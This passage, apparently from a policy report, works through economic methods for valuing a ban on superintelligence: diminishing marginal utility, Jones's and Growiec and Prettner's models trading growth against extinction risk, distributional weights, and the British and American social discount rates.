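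Several of the White House's reviewers asked for more transparency than a single average provides. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania suggested using multiple baselines, and Romer thought it essential to publish costs and benefits year by year so that others could rework them. For a superintelligence ban, that would mean publishing every row, with its probability, next to the total. A minister who thinks explosive growth has a 1% chance could then see why a colleague who says 5% estimates that the ban would cost almost four times as much.

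## From output to welfare: how much a very large gain is worth

The 20-year ban in the last example had an expected cost of about ten times today's output, nearly all of it from a 5% chance of 30% growth. This estimate counts a dollar equally now and in an economy 190 times as large, though it would almost certainly do people less good in the larger economy. An extra $40,000 a year changes the life of someone who lives on $40,000, but someone who spends $4 million would hardly notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and an analyst has to allow for it before comparing lost growth with lives.

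### The utility function and its ceiling

The standard utility function turns a person's yearly consumption, c, into a measure of welfare, u:

u(c) = c^(1−μ) / (1 − μ), or u(c) = ln c when μ = 1.

The elasticity of marginal utility, μ, sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar keeps half its worth at μ = 1, 42% at μ = 1.25 and a quarter at μ = 2. If consumption rises to k times today's level, welfare rises each year by ln k at μ = 1, and otherwise by

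(1 − k^(1−μ)) / (μ − 1).

The unit here is a year of today's consumption, with every dollar worth what the next dollar is worth to people now.

| Rise in consumption | Simple addition | μ = 1 | μ = 1.25 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 9 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Hundredfold | 99 | 4.61 | 2.74 | 0.99 |
| Infinite | infinite | infinite | 4 | 1 |

At μ = 1, every tenfold rise adds the same amount of welfare. When μ is above 1, each tenfold rise adds less than the one before, and the total welfare gain never exceeds 1/(μ − 1). At μ = 2, the first tenfold rise adds 90% of the welfare that infinite wealth would add. At μ = 1.25, it adds 44%, so welfare approaches its limit much more slowly.

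The choice of μ therefore matters a great deal. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set it at 1, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The discount rate also depends on μ, and in June 2026 the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who reviewed that rate for HM Treasury, recommended a μ of 1.25 and gave a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. Their technical annexes compare several British estimates. Tax schedules imply about 1.5, if governments mean every taxpayer to give up the same amount of welfare. Surveys of life satisfaction imply 1.3, and the amount of insurance people buy implies 2.2.

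The next table applies these values to the 20-year ban, assuming that everyone's consumption rises in line with output.

| | Simple addition | μ = 1 | μ = 1.25 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected forgone gain in year 20 | 10.2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Share from the 30% growth scenario | 92% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Fall in the total if that scenario's probability drops from 5% to 1% | 74% | 36% | 28% | 16% |

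The expected loss shrinks by a factor of 19 to 62 and depends much less on the scenario that economists know least about. At μ = 2, the modest 4% growth path contributes most to the loss. A μ above 1 also keeps the welfare gain finite in models where output becomes infinite, so the analyst no longer needs an arbitrary cap.

### What goes wrong when an analyst adds up lost GDP

Cost-benefit analysis rests on willingness to pay, which becomes ambiguous when the change is very large. A woman who consumes $40,000 a year cannot pay more than that for a tenfold rise in her consumption, but she would need another $360,000 a year to compensate her fully for forgoing it. What people would pay and what they would accept in compensation are almost the same for a carbon monoxide alarm, but here they differ by a factor of at least nine. An analyst who adds up lost GDP is implicitly using the larger figure.

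Freeman and Groom point out that present-value calculations assume a project ten times as large is worth ten times as much, and that two projects together are worth the sum of their separate values. Suppose that one AI system would raise consumption from 1 to 5.5, and a second would add another 4.5. At μ = 1, each is worth 1.70 on its own, but the pair is worth 2.30. If two departments each assessed one system and an official added the results, the total would be 3.41, almost 50% too high. For projects this large, Freeman and Groom advised HM Treasury to use explicit welfare analysis, which means working directly with the utility function.

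Prices cause a similar problem. Suppose people buy 10 million hours of legal advice a year at $300 an hour, then AI cuts the price to $1 and total spending stays at $3 billion as the price falls. People now get 3 billion hours. At the old price, the extra hours would be worth $897 billion, but people buy most of them only because they are cheap. Adding up what people would have paid for each extra hour, and subtracting the change in spending, which is zero, gives a benefit of $3 billion × ln 300, or about $17 billion. The old price overstates this benefit about fiftyfold, while the change in spending doesn't reflect it at all. Statisticians adjust GDP for falling prices, so official figures would include part of the $17 billion, but they measure free services poorly.

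GDP can also overstate what people get because it includes investment, and an AI boom would need a lot of chips, power stations and robots. If a country raised investment from 20% of output to 50% and consumed the rest, a tenfold rise in output would raise consumption only 6.25-fold. At μ = 1, that cuts the yearly welfare gain from 2.30 to 1.83. An assessment should therefore start from forecasts of consumption and add an estimate for free or much cheaper services.

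### Jones's trade of growth against extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the same utility function to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance h of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. After T years of AI, expected welfare is proportional to

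e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption at the start.

This requires a value for being alive. Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero and adds a constant to the utility function so that life at today's consumption is better than death. He finds the constant from the VSL. If that is $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, a year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Call this ratio v(c). Another year of AI costs h × v(c) and gains g, both in years of consumption, so the society should continue until

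v(c) = g / h.

The size of the population and the discount rate cancel out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

With growth of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, g/h is 10. The society therefore runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. The table gives Jones's results, plus a row calculated from his formula for the British reviewers' μ of 1.25.

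| μ | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At μ = 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth a one-in-three chance of human extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2%, g/h is only 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that. The society should then not start running the AI at any μ in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody can measure the yearly risk to within one percentage point, so at μ = 1 a government cannot use the model to decide whether to run the AI for 40 years or ban it today.

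Rich and poor people should also disagree about the gamble. At μ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years' to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person should accept AI that brings 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk, while the richer person should refuse it even at 1%. An assessment that gave standing to the whole world would therefore include billions of people with more reason than Americans to take the risk.

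If consumption rose tenfold, the value of a year of life would rise to about $3.3 million at μ = 1 and $28 million at μ = 2. An analyst working in dollars who assumes tenfold incomes in the baseline, but values the lives a ban would save at today's VSL, therefore makes the ban look much worse than it is.

### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, consumption grows over time, and society faces a single extinction risk on the day it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth is either 10% a year or immediately infinite, and the death rate either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case. Jones uses μ = 1.01 in place of μ = 1, and the 1.25 row again follows from his formula.

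| μ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 40% | 32% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At μ = 2, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because people are already near the maximum welfare that consumption can provide. Longer lives, which Jones describes as being "in the same units" as extinction, justify about six times as much risk. An extra year of life adds a full year of welfare however rich the person is, so extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do.

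In the model, a death rate works like a discount rate because it shrinks the number of people alive to enjoy the future. Jones's discount rate net of births is 1%, so halving the 1% death rate cuts the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%. A steady stream of welfare is then worth a third more, and a 25% risk of losing everything would cancel that gain. At μ = 2, halving the death rate would justify a 26% risk even without extra growth.

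This is probably the best argument against a ban, and it depends on how medicine would advance under one. If drug-discovery systems, which would stay legal, could halve the death rate, the country would still get the longer lives, and at μ = 2 the acceptable risk would drop back to about 5%. If only superintelligence could halve it, the case for going ahead is much stronger. Jones compares having the AI with never having it, but a temporary ban would forgo the benefits only for the years of delay.

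The value of longer lives also depends on how much weight the analyst gives to future people. When Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at μ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If people also live longer, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In that version, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. To test whether this growth drives the result, Jones tries a simpler case with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, and finds that doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a 50% risk.

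Many people will find these figures appalling. One reason, Jones says, is that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same odds. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse, for example because extinction also ends every culture and family line, should accept less risk than the table shows. Jones adds that waiting may be better than either choice if research can make the AI safer.

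### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner compare a wider set of futures and reach a much more cautious result. They argue that human managers, politicians and generals would slow an otherwise automated economy, so explosive growth requires AI to take over the decisions. If people stay in charge, consumption grows 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. If AI takes over, consumption grows much faster, but humanity may die out immediately, die out later or survive forever. The two economists assume that a takeover is irreversible, and they leave out any gain from longer lives. These are their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

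| | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 42 years | 379 years |
| Acceptable risk that keeps rising with consumption | very small | none |

At μ = 1, the modelled society would accept certain extinction in 42 years in exchange for the boom before it. It would also give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds if consumption really grows 30% a year, because the sacrifice sets people back only about seven years. But the cut would be severe at first, leaving someone on $40,000 with $5,000.

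The 0.001% comes largely from where they put the zero on the welfare scale. Setting it at bare subsistence is reasonable, but their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be 85 cents a year. At μ = 2 that person is already within 0.002% of the welfare ceiling and has almost nothing to gain from growth. A year of life would be worth $1.9 billion, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derives from what people pay for safety. Moving the zero so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, raises the acceptable risk at μ = 2 from 0.001% to about 8%. At μ = 1 the same change has a much smaller proportional effect, raising the acceptable risk from 45% to 59%.

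One of their other findings cannot be right. They report that at μ = 2 society should accept a 30% risk of immediate extinction followed by a second 30% risk, as long as the second is at least 1,785 years away. By their own calculation, a 30% immediate risk is already about 26,000 times too high, so no delay to the second risk could make the gamble acceptable. A department that wants to cite the paper should use the μ = 1 results, or redo the μ = 2 results with a realistic value of life.

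### Who receives the gain

All these models give everyone the same consumption. Growiec and colleagues instead expect that AI that can do every job would shrink wages as a share of income and, without redistribution, give most of the gains to a small group of owners. They report how unequal the United States already is using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

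For example, an invented country has 99 workers who consume 1 unit each and one owner who consumes 20. AI then raises total consumption tenfold, from 119 to 1,190.

| Who gets the extra 1,071 | Total welfare gain at μ = 1.25 |
|---|---|
| Everyone's consumption rises tenfold | 174 |
| The owner gets 90%, the workers share 10% | 68 |
| The owner gets all of it | 1.2 |

If the owner gets everything, the boom produces less than 1% of the welfare it would have if everyone had shared in it. A 1.2% fall in the workers' consumption would then make the boom a net loss, and the ban a net gain even if AI posed no danger. Giving the workers a tenth of the extra consumption restores almost 40% of the welfare. The extreme case is unlikely, because cheaper goods would help workers too, but an analyst cannot value the forgone gain without forecasting taxes and benefits.

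Distributional weights are the standard tool for valuing gains that are shared unequally. Under the Green Book, a group's weight is its median income divided by the national median, raised to the power −ε. The Treasury has used an ε of 1.3, and Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 to match their value for μ. At 1.25, a pound to someone on half the median income counts 2.4 times as much as a pound to someone on the median. Freeman and Groom also told HM Treasury that departments apply the weights inconsistently. The revoked 2023 version of Circular A-4 used the same formula with an ε of 1.4, which gives a weight of 2.6 at half the median. Under the reinstated 2003 version, American agencies count every dollar equally in the main total and describe separately who gains and who loses.

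These weights would help in valuing an AI boom, but they also work only for small changes. In the example, the owner starts at 20 times the median, so the weight is 0.024 and the extra 1,071 counts as 25. The true welfare gain is 1.2. The weighted figure is too high because the weight reflects the owner's income before the boom, while most of the money arrives after the owner has become far richer.

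Some economists prefer to omit distributional weights and leave inequality to the tax system, since taxes can usually redistribute money at a lower cost than regulations can. This reasoning works well for ordinary rules, whose gains are small and scattered. For a superintelligence ban, omitting the weights means assuming that a future government will tax the richest companies in history and share out the proceeds. That might happen, but the assessment should state the assumption and show the result without it.

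### How far to trust the utility function

A critic could say that the choice of utility function settles the answer in advance. Even infinite wealth cannot justify much risk if μ is above 1, but it justifies any risk short of certain extinction if μ is 1 or less. Jones calls the second result "unappealing" and notes that economists usually prefer values above 1. Disliking a result is a weak reason to reject a value of μ if the purpose is to find out what that value implies, but there is also independent evidence for a μ above 1. According to the annexes for HM Treasury, Groom and Maddison pooled the British estimates and found a μ of 1.53, with a 95% range of 1.44 to 1.61.

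That study assumes that one number describes people's attitudes to risk, inequality and the timing of consumption, which may not be true. Freeman and Groom treat insurance as weak evidence for setting a discount rate. But attitudes to risk seem more relevant to a gamble with extinction, and insurance gives the highest estimate of all, 2.2. Growiec and Prettner defend their μ = 1 case partly by arguing that the few executives who decide whether to build the AI are probably more willing to take risks than most people. That may help predict what companies will do, but it is no reason for a government to adopt the executives' preferences.

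Whether welfare has a ceiling also matters less than the critic suggests. At μ = 1.25 it has one, yet in Jones's model it is still worth accepting a 32% risk of extinction for infinite consumption. A very large gain can also be worth relatively little when welfare has no ceiling. Suppose μ is 2 until consumption has risen tenfold and 1 from then on. A millionfold rise would then be worth 2.05 years of today's consumption, compared with 13.8 if μ were 1 throughout. The result depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value over the first few doublings, and economists have some evidence about those.

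The British estimates of μ come from people with ordinary incomes in a rich country, so there is much less evidence about its value at far higher incomes. Nobody has observed a society 100 times as rich as ours. A tenfold rise is closer to what has been observed. Jones notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and that living standards in the United States are around 50 times those in the poorest countries. For a tenfold gain, an analyst can reasonably use the measured values. For a hundredfold gain, the assessment should show how the result changes if μ rises or falls as income grows.

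New goods are harder to value. In 1870, someone with 18 times the average income still could not buy antibiotics, and a utility function based on the goods of that time would have left out their value. AI might produce things that no amount of money can buy today, which would raise the ceiling. Jones's model allows for longer lives, but not for new pleasures, abilities or kinds of experience. At μ = 2, if new goods raised the ceiling by only a tenth, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 15.6%. New technology could also lower welfare at any given income, for example by leaving people without useful work. Economists have no estimate of either effect, so a department could only show how large each would have to be to change its advice.

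## Discounting gains and losses that lie decades ahead

The estimates of welfare lost under the 20-year ban cover year 20 alone, valued as if it had already arrived. To compare effects in different years, a government reduces the value of later ones by a yearly percentage called the social discount rate. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% lowers the value of five years of benefits from carbon monoxide alarms only from $45.8 million to $41 million, but it shrinks the value of a benefit that arrives in a century by a factor of 45.

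### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula for the discount rate comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on how much a country should save. Under this formula, a government may value a later dollar less for two reasons. It may care less about welfare simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference and write as δ. An extra dollar will also do people less good if they are richer by then.

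To put this in symbols, suppose that consumption per person is c today and grows at a rate g, so that it reaches c(1 + g)^t after t years. With the utility function used above, an extra dollar adds c^(−μ) of welfare for someone who consumes c. Compared with a dollar today, a dollar in year t therefore adds

(1 + g)^(−μt) / (1 + δ)^t.

The discount rate r has to produce the same markdown, 1/(1 + r)^t. Setting the two equal gives

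1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ,

and for small rates this is very close to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg.

If the rate of pure time preference (δ) is 0.5%, the elasticity of marginal utility (μ) is 1.25 and consumption growth (g) is 2% a year, the discount rate (r = δ + μg) is 3%. Of that, 0.5 points discount the future simply because it comes later, and 2.5 points discount it because people will be richer. If growth stopped, r would fall to 0.5%. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, r would be −0.75%, and a dollar next year would count for more than a dollar now.

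### The official rates

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires American agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate approximates what savers earn on long-term government bonds after inflation. The higher rate is the average pre-tax return on private investment, which the country loses if a rule displaces that investment. British officials call this second approach the social opportunity cost, and HM Treasury used it until 2003, when it switched to a rate built on the Ramsey rule, starting at 3.5%. At the Budget on October 28, 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut to 3%, which the University of York (2026) calls the first significant change to discounting in the Green Book in a quarter of a century.

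| Rate | Where it applies | Value today of $1 trillion due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US default in the revoked 2023 circular | $552 billion |
| 3% | Britain now; the lower US rate | $412 billion |
| 3.5% | Britain until October 2026 | $356 billion |
| 7% | The higher US rate | $131 billion |

The British cut in the discount rate raises the present value of a benefit due in 30 years by 16%. This is modest compared with the effect of choosing between the two American rates, which give present values that differ by a factor of three for the same benefit.

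In climate policy, a low discount rate favors caution because the costs come first and the benefits later. But a low rate may weaken the case for a superintelligence ban. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill people in year 10, while the largest economic gains would arrive in year 30. At 3%, a dollar of loss in year 10 counts 1.8 times as much as a dollar of gain in year 30, but at 7% it counts 3.9 times as much. An agency that values deaths at the VSL in the year they happen would therefore find the ban more attractive at the higher rate.

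### Why faster growth needs a higher rate

The growth that makes the forgone gain large also raises the discount rate. With the same δ and μ as before and growth of 10% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 13%. A dollar received in 30 years is then worth about 2.6 cents today, compared with 41 cents at 3%. An analyst who forecasts 10% growth but discounts at 3% is valuing the gains as if their recipients will consume less than twice as much as people do today, although the forecast implies they will consume 17 times as much.

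The problem already exists on a small scale. In their review for HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom found that some departments assumed their projects' benefits would grow at rates that did not match the 2% growth built into the discount rate.

Raising the discount rate to 13% is right for a small project, such as a flood wall that would save a few million dollars in year 30 of the boom, but that rate is too high for valuing the boom itself. If consumption grows at 10% a year for 30 years, instead of 2% under a ban, it reaches 17.4 times today's level instead of 1.8 times. The gain in year 30 is therefore 15.6 times today's consumption.

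| How the analyst values the year-30 gain | Value now (today's yearly consumption = 1) |
|---|---|
| Discount at 3%, the rate for 2% growth | 6.4 |
| Discount at 13%, the rate for 10% growth | 0.40 |
| Convert to welfare at μ = 1.25, then discount at δ = 0.5% | 1.3 |

At 3%, the analyst values all 15.6 units as if they went to people who consume 1.8, and at 13%, as if they went to people who already consume 17.4. Each unit raises consumption, from 1.8 before the first to 17.4 after the last, so the true value lies in between. Only the welfare calculation captures this, because it values each unit at the level of consumption people have reached when they receive it.

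The last row uses 0.5% because the utility function already accounts for people being richer. Converting the gain into welfare and then discounting it at 3% would adjust for this twice. This mistake is easy to make because 3% is the rate printed in the guidance.

For the 20-year ban, the expected forgone gain in year 20 was 10.2 times today's output. Discounting it at the official US rates gives 5.6 times today's output at 3% and 2.6 times at 7%. Discounting each growth scenario at its own Ramsey rate gives 0.15 times, and the welfare method gives 0.33 times. Compared with the welfare method, the official rates overstate the loss by factors of about 17 and 8.

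Lives that a ban might save need the same care in discounting. In Jones's model, with μ at 1.25 and a year of life worth six years of consumption today, the value of a year of life would rise about 48-fold over 30 years of 10% growth. After discounting, a year of life saved in year 30 should count for about 1.15 times a year saved now, since life would be more pleasant by then. An analyst who kept today's VSL and discounted at 13% would count it as 0.026 of a year saved now, which is too low by a factor of 45.

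British officials discount health effects at a separate rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would abolish that rate. Departments would instead convert each year's health effects into money, using a value that grows over time, and then discount them like everything else. If the value grows 2% a year, they say, the results barely change. But 2% suits ordinary times, and a department that forecast an economic boom would need the value to grow much faster.

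### Uncertain growth and declining rates

Nobody knows what the growth rate will be 30 years ahead, so an analyst has to average over several possibilities. The correct procedure is to average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today in each case) and then find the single rate that gives that average.

Suppose growth has a 95% chance of being 2% and a 5% chance of being 10%. The two Ramsey discount rates are 3% and 13%, and their probability-weighted average is 3.5%. The average discount factor over 30 years, however, corresponds to a rate of only 3.2%. A dollar received in 30 years is worth almost nothing today if the boom happens, so a 5% chance of the boom lowers the dollar's expected present value by about 5%. Spread over 30 years, that reduction adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the 3% annual rate that would apply without the boom.

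This can mislead anyone assessing a ban, because an unlikely boom barely changes the blended discount rate yet contributes most of the expected gain in output. For the 20-year ban, applying the blended rate of 4.7% to the whole expected gain gives 4.1, more than 12 times the welfare figure. The analyst therefore needs to calculate each scenario separately before averaging.

Averaging discount factors also explains why some governments use lower rates for the distant future. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4% forever, the blended rate is 2.2% over 30 years and 1.6% over 100. At 4%, a dollar due in a century is worth 2 cents today, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the 1% case.

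Britain adopted declining rates in 2003, and other governments followed. Until October the British rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125, the last year the Treasury counted. Freeman and Groom recommended 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same three periods. These are forward rates, so each one applies only to the years in its own period. At the recommended rates, a pound due in year 50 is discounted at 3% for 30 years and 2.5% for 20 years, so it is worth 25 pence today.

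The two economists re-estimated the schedule from British consumption data for 1830 to 2025. Past fluctuations in growth were too mild and too short to justify much of a decline. They got a steep decline only by allowing for a permanent change in growth, and the changes they had in mind were to slower growth. Many experts they surveyed expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The British schedule therefore declines because growth might stagnate. The British data contain no explosive growth, so the schedule provides no basis for deciding how to treat it.

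### What the British review recommended

Freeman and Groom kept the Ramsey rule but changed most of what goes into it.

| | Old rate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare disasters (R) | none | −0.5% |
| Result of the rule | 2.5% | 1.875% |
| Rate for risk-free benefits | 2.5% | 2% |
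| Risk adjustment (L) | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the British average for 1949 to 1999. The new figure is close to the average of the past 50 years and to the long-term forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. A range of 1% to 1.75% was considered plausible. A British department that discounts at 3% therefore assumes slow growth and no transformative AI.

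They want the Treasury to review the discount rate every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change substantially. If the Treasury expected 10% growth, it would have to raise the rate for every road and hospital too, and few long-lived projects would pass a cost-benefit test. A minister does not really believe a forecast of explosive growth if they cite it against a ban but still support building a railway that takes 40 years to pay for itself.

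The rare-disaster term is new. If a severe slump is possible, an extra pound in the future might reach people when they badly need it, so it is worth more today. Suppose consumption grows steadily except for a 1% chance each year of a permanent 30% drop. At μ = 1.25, an extra pound is worth 56% more after such a drop. A 1% chance of that adds about 0.56% a year to the value of a future pound, which lowers the discount rate by about half a percentage point. These figures are invented, but the reviewers settled on an adjustment of the same size.

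The Ramsey rule then gives 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after looking at other evidence, including bond yields, their survey and foreign guidance. They consider the rule a useful simplification and warn against taking it too literally.

Their treatment of L matters most for a superintelligence ban. The old 1% allowance for catastrophe combined the risks that humanity dies out, that individuals die and that a project becomes obsolete, and the guidance never specified how much was for each. If all of it had been for extinction, officials would have been assuming a 63% chance that humanity dies out within a century.

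Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but replaced its justification. Most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. A new railway carries more passengers in a boom, when people need the benefit least. L now allows for that. Under the older Arrow–Lind theorem, a government can ignore such risks because it spreads them over many taxpayers, but spreading does not help when a slump hits all taxpayers at once. Theory pointed to an adjustment of about 0.5%, the survey to about 1% and financial markets to 1.9%. Freeman and Groom chose 1%.

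This change mostly affects how the calculation is set out for an ordinary project, but it corrects a real error for a ban. Under the old reading, officials discounted the future partly for the risk of extinction and treated that risk as fixed, even though the main purpose of the ban is to reduce it. Under the new reading, an assessor has to state the yearly chance of extinction with and without the ban, then multiply later benefits by the chance that humanity survives to that point. If the yearly chance of extinction is 0.5% without the ban and 0.1% with it, humanity's chance of reaching year 30 is 86% without the ban and 97% with it.

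Freeman and Groom want explicit welfare analysis for transformational projects, partly because these "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself", which a standard discount rate takes as given. They also recommend it for any effect more than 125 years away. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, by a task group from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, lists technological innovation among the transformational changes that conventional appraisal finds difficult. If the Treasury still insists on a discount rate for transformational projects, Freeman and Groom would keep the risk-free part unchanged and let departments vary L where they have evidence.

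According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The headline rate and the five-yearly reviews are settled, but a department would have to check the Treasury's formal response and the revised Green Book before using the reviewers' other recommendations, especially their advice on transformational projects and their special rate for what they call social insurance.

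### Whether a ban is social insurance

Freeman and Groom define social insurance projects as "public interventions designed to mitigate severe downside systemic risks to society", such as preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. The benefits of these projects are largest when the economy is collapsing. Freeman and Groom would replace the 1% risk adjustment for them with −0.5%, giving a rate of 1.5% for 30 years, then 1% up to year 75 and 0.75% after that. A trillion pounds due in 30 years would be worth £640 billion instead of £412 billion. A department would first have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies.

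A superintelligence ban seems to fit at first. Its supporters want it to prevent a severe risk to the whole of society, and like counter-terrorism, it would work by preventing the disaster. Some of the disasters they fear closely resemble the reviewers' examples. If terrorists used an AI system to start a pandemic that halved consumption, an extra pound would be worth 2.4 times as much to the survivors as before.

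The insurance argument fits extinction less well. A low rate makes sense for insurance because people in a slump are poor and an extra pound helps them a great deal. After extinction there is nobody to help, so the reason for the low rate disappears. A ban that prevented extinction would save people's whole lives, including lives spent in good times. An analyst has to value those lives as a separate benefit, because adjusting the discount rate cannot account for them.

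An AI disaster might also strike during a boom and leave society richer than it is today, whereas the reviewers justify the low rate by pointing to futures in which society is much poorer. If consumption had risen fivefold and a disaster then halved it, the survivors would still be 2.5 times as rich as people are now, and an extra pound would be worth less than a third of what it is worth today.

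Supporters of a ban could also weaken their case by asking for the 1.5% rate, because a department would apply it to the ban's costs as well. One of those costs is the forgone gain, which depends on the economy doing well more than almost any other item in public policy, since it consists of the boom itself. By the reviewers' reasoning, it should be discounted at a higher rate than an ordinary project. Using 1.5% instead of 3% would raise the present value of a loss due in 30 years by 55%.

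A department could reasonably use 1.5% only for disasters that leave survivors poorer than people are today. But it would then be using different rates for different parts of one policy, and it might as well do the explicit welfare analysis. Freeman and Groom add, in a passage on the environment, that irreversible outcomes such as extinction call for methods that put a value on keeping options open.

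### How much future people count

Explicit welfare analysis still needs a value for δ. Ramsey thought it indefensible to care less about people's enjoyment only because it comes later, and many philosophers agree. Someone born in 2100 has not chosen to wait for anything and will feel pain as sharply as someone born in 2000.

The usual defense of a positive δ is that people are impatient. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Matthew Taylor says discounting "really comes down to human nature", and gives the example of children counting the days to a birthday. His colleague Hayden Holmes points out that many people would happily accept slightly worse health now in return for better health later. Impatience within one's own life is also weak evidence about how to treat other people's lives. A stronger defense is that with δ at zero and a very long future, today's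 generation might have to give up most of what it has for later generations. A small chance of extinction is also a reason to discount, but a ban would change that chance, so the calculation should account for it separately from δ.

Economists who accept the same formula have chosen very different rates for discounting future welfare. In the debate over climate policy, Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus used 1.5%. At Stern's rate, a person's welfare a century from now counts 90% as much as a person's welfare today. It counts 61% as much at the British rate of 0.5%, and 23% as much at Nordhaus's rate.

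The effect on a superintelligence ban depends on whether the ban ends. Suppose superintelligence would immediately raise everyone's consumption tenfold, with some risk of extinction, and that a ten-year delay would remove the risk. With μ at 1.25 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least this much risk:

| δ | Risk the delay must remove |
|---|---|
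| 0.1% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 0.5% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1.5% | 3.1 percentage points |

A low δ strengthens the case for a temporary ban because a ten-year delay gives up only ten years of gains, while extinction destroys the whole future, which counts for more when δ is low. If the ban were permanent, the country would also lose the gains forever, so δ would cancel out and the ban would have to remove 23 percentage points of risk at any of the three values. An analyst who mistakenly discounted welfare at 3% would require the ten-year delay to remove 5.8 percentage points of risk, over five times the correct figure for Britain.

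These results assume that future people have full standing. If only people alive today count, and 1% of them die each year as in Jones's model, a δ of 0.5% becomes an effective rate of 1.5%, and the delay must remove 3.1 points.

British departments used to show the effect of setting δ to zero for very long-term projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) also had special rules for policies that irreversibly shift wealth between generations over more than 50 years, which a lasting ban on superintelligence might well do. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to drop the alternative calculation and commit to one rate, and departments to publish the undiscounted effects year by year so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is more flexible than their proposal, since an agency whose rule affects future generations may add a calculation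 at a rate below 3%.

Using one published rate prevents a department from picking whichever value suits its minister. But when the required reduction in risk ranges from 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points depending on the rate, a reader would want to see all three results. A table of undiscounted yearly effects does not replace them, because few ministers could work out the answer from it.

### Interest rates as evidence about AI

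Analysts can also use the Ramsey rule in reverse, to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have good reason to borrow now and little reason to save. Those who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that either expectation would raise long-term inflation-adjusted interest rates before transformative AI arrived. They conclude from the low rates they observed that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, whether safe or deadly.

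British rates were still low in June 2026. According to Freeman and Groom, the yield after inflation was 1.7% on ten-year government bonds and 2.2% on 30-year bonds. With their values for δ, μ and rare disasters, 2.2% corresponds to growth of about 1.8% a year for three decades. The yield of around 5% that Holmes mentions for five-year bonds is not comparable, because an ordinary bond's yield includes compensation for inflation.

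Investors may be wrong. Few of them trade on what will happen in 30 years, and one who bet on a boom might lose money for a decade before being proved right. An investor who expected extinction could benefit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand.

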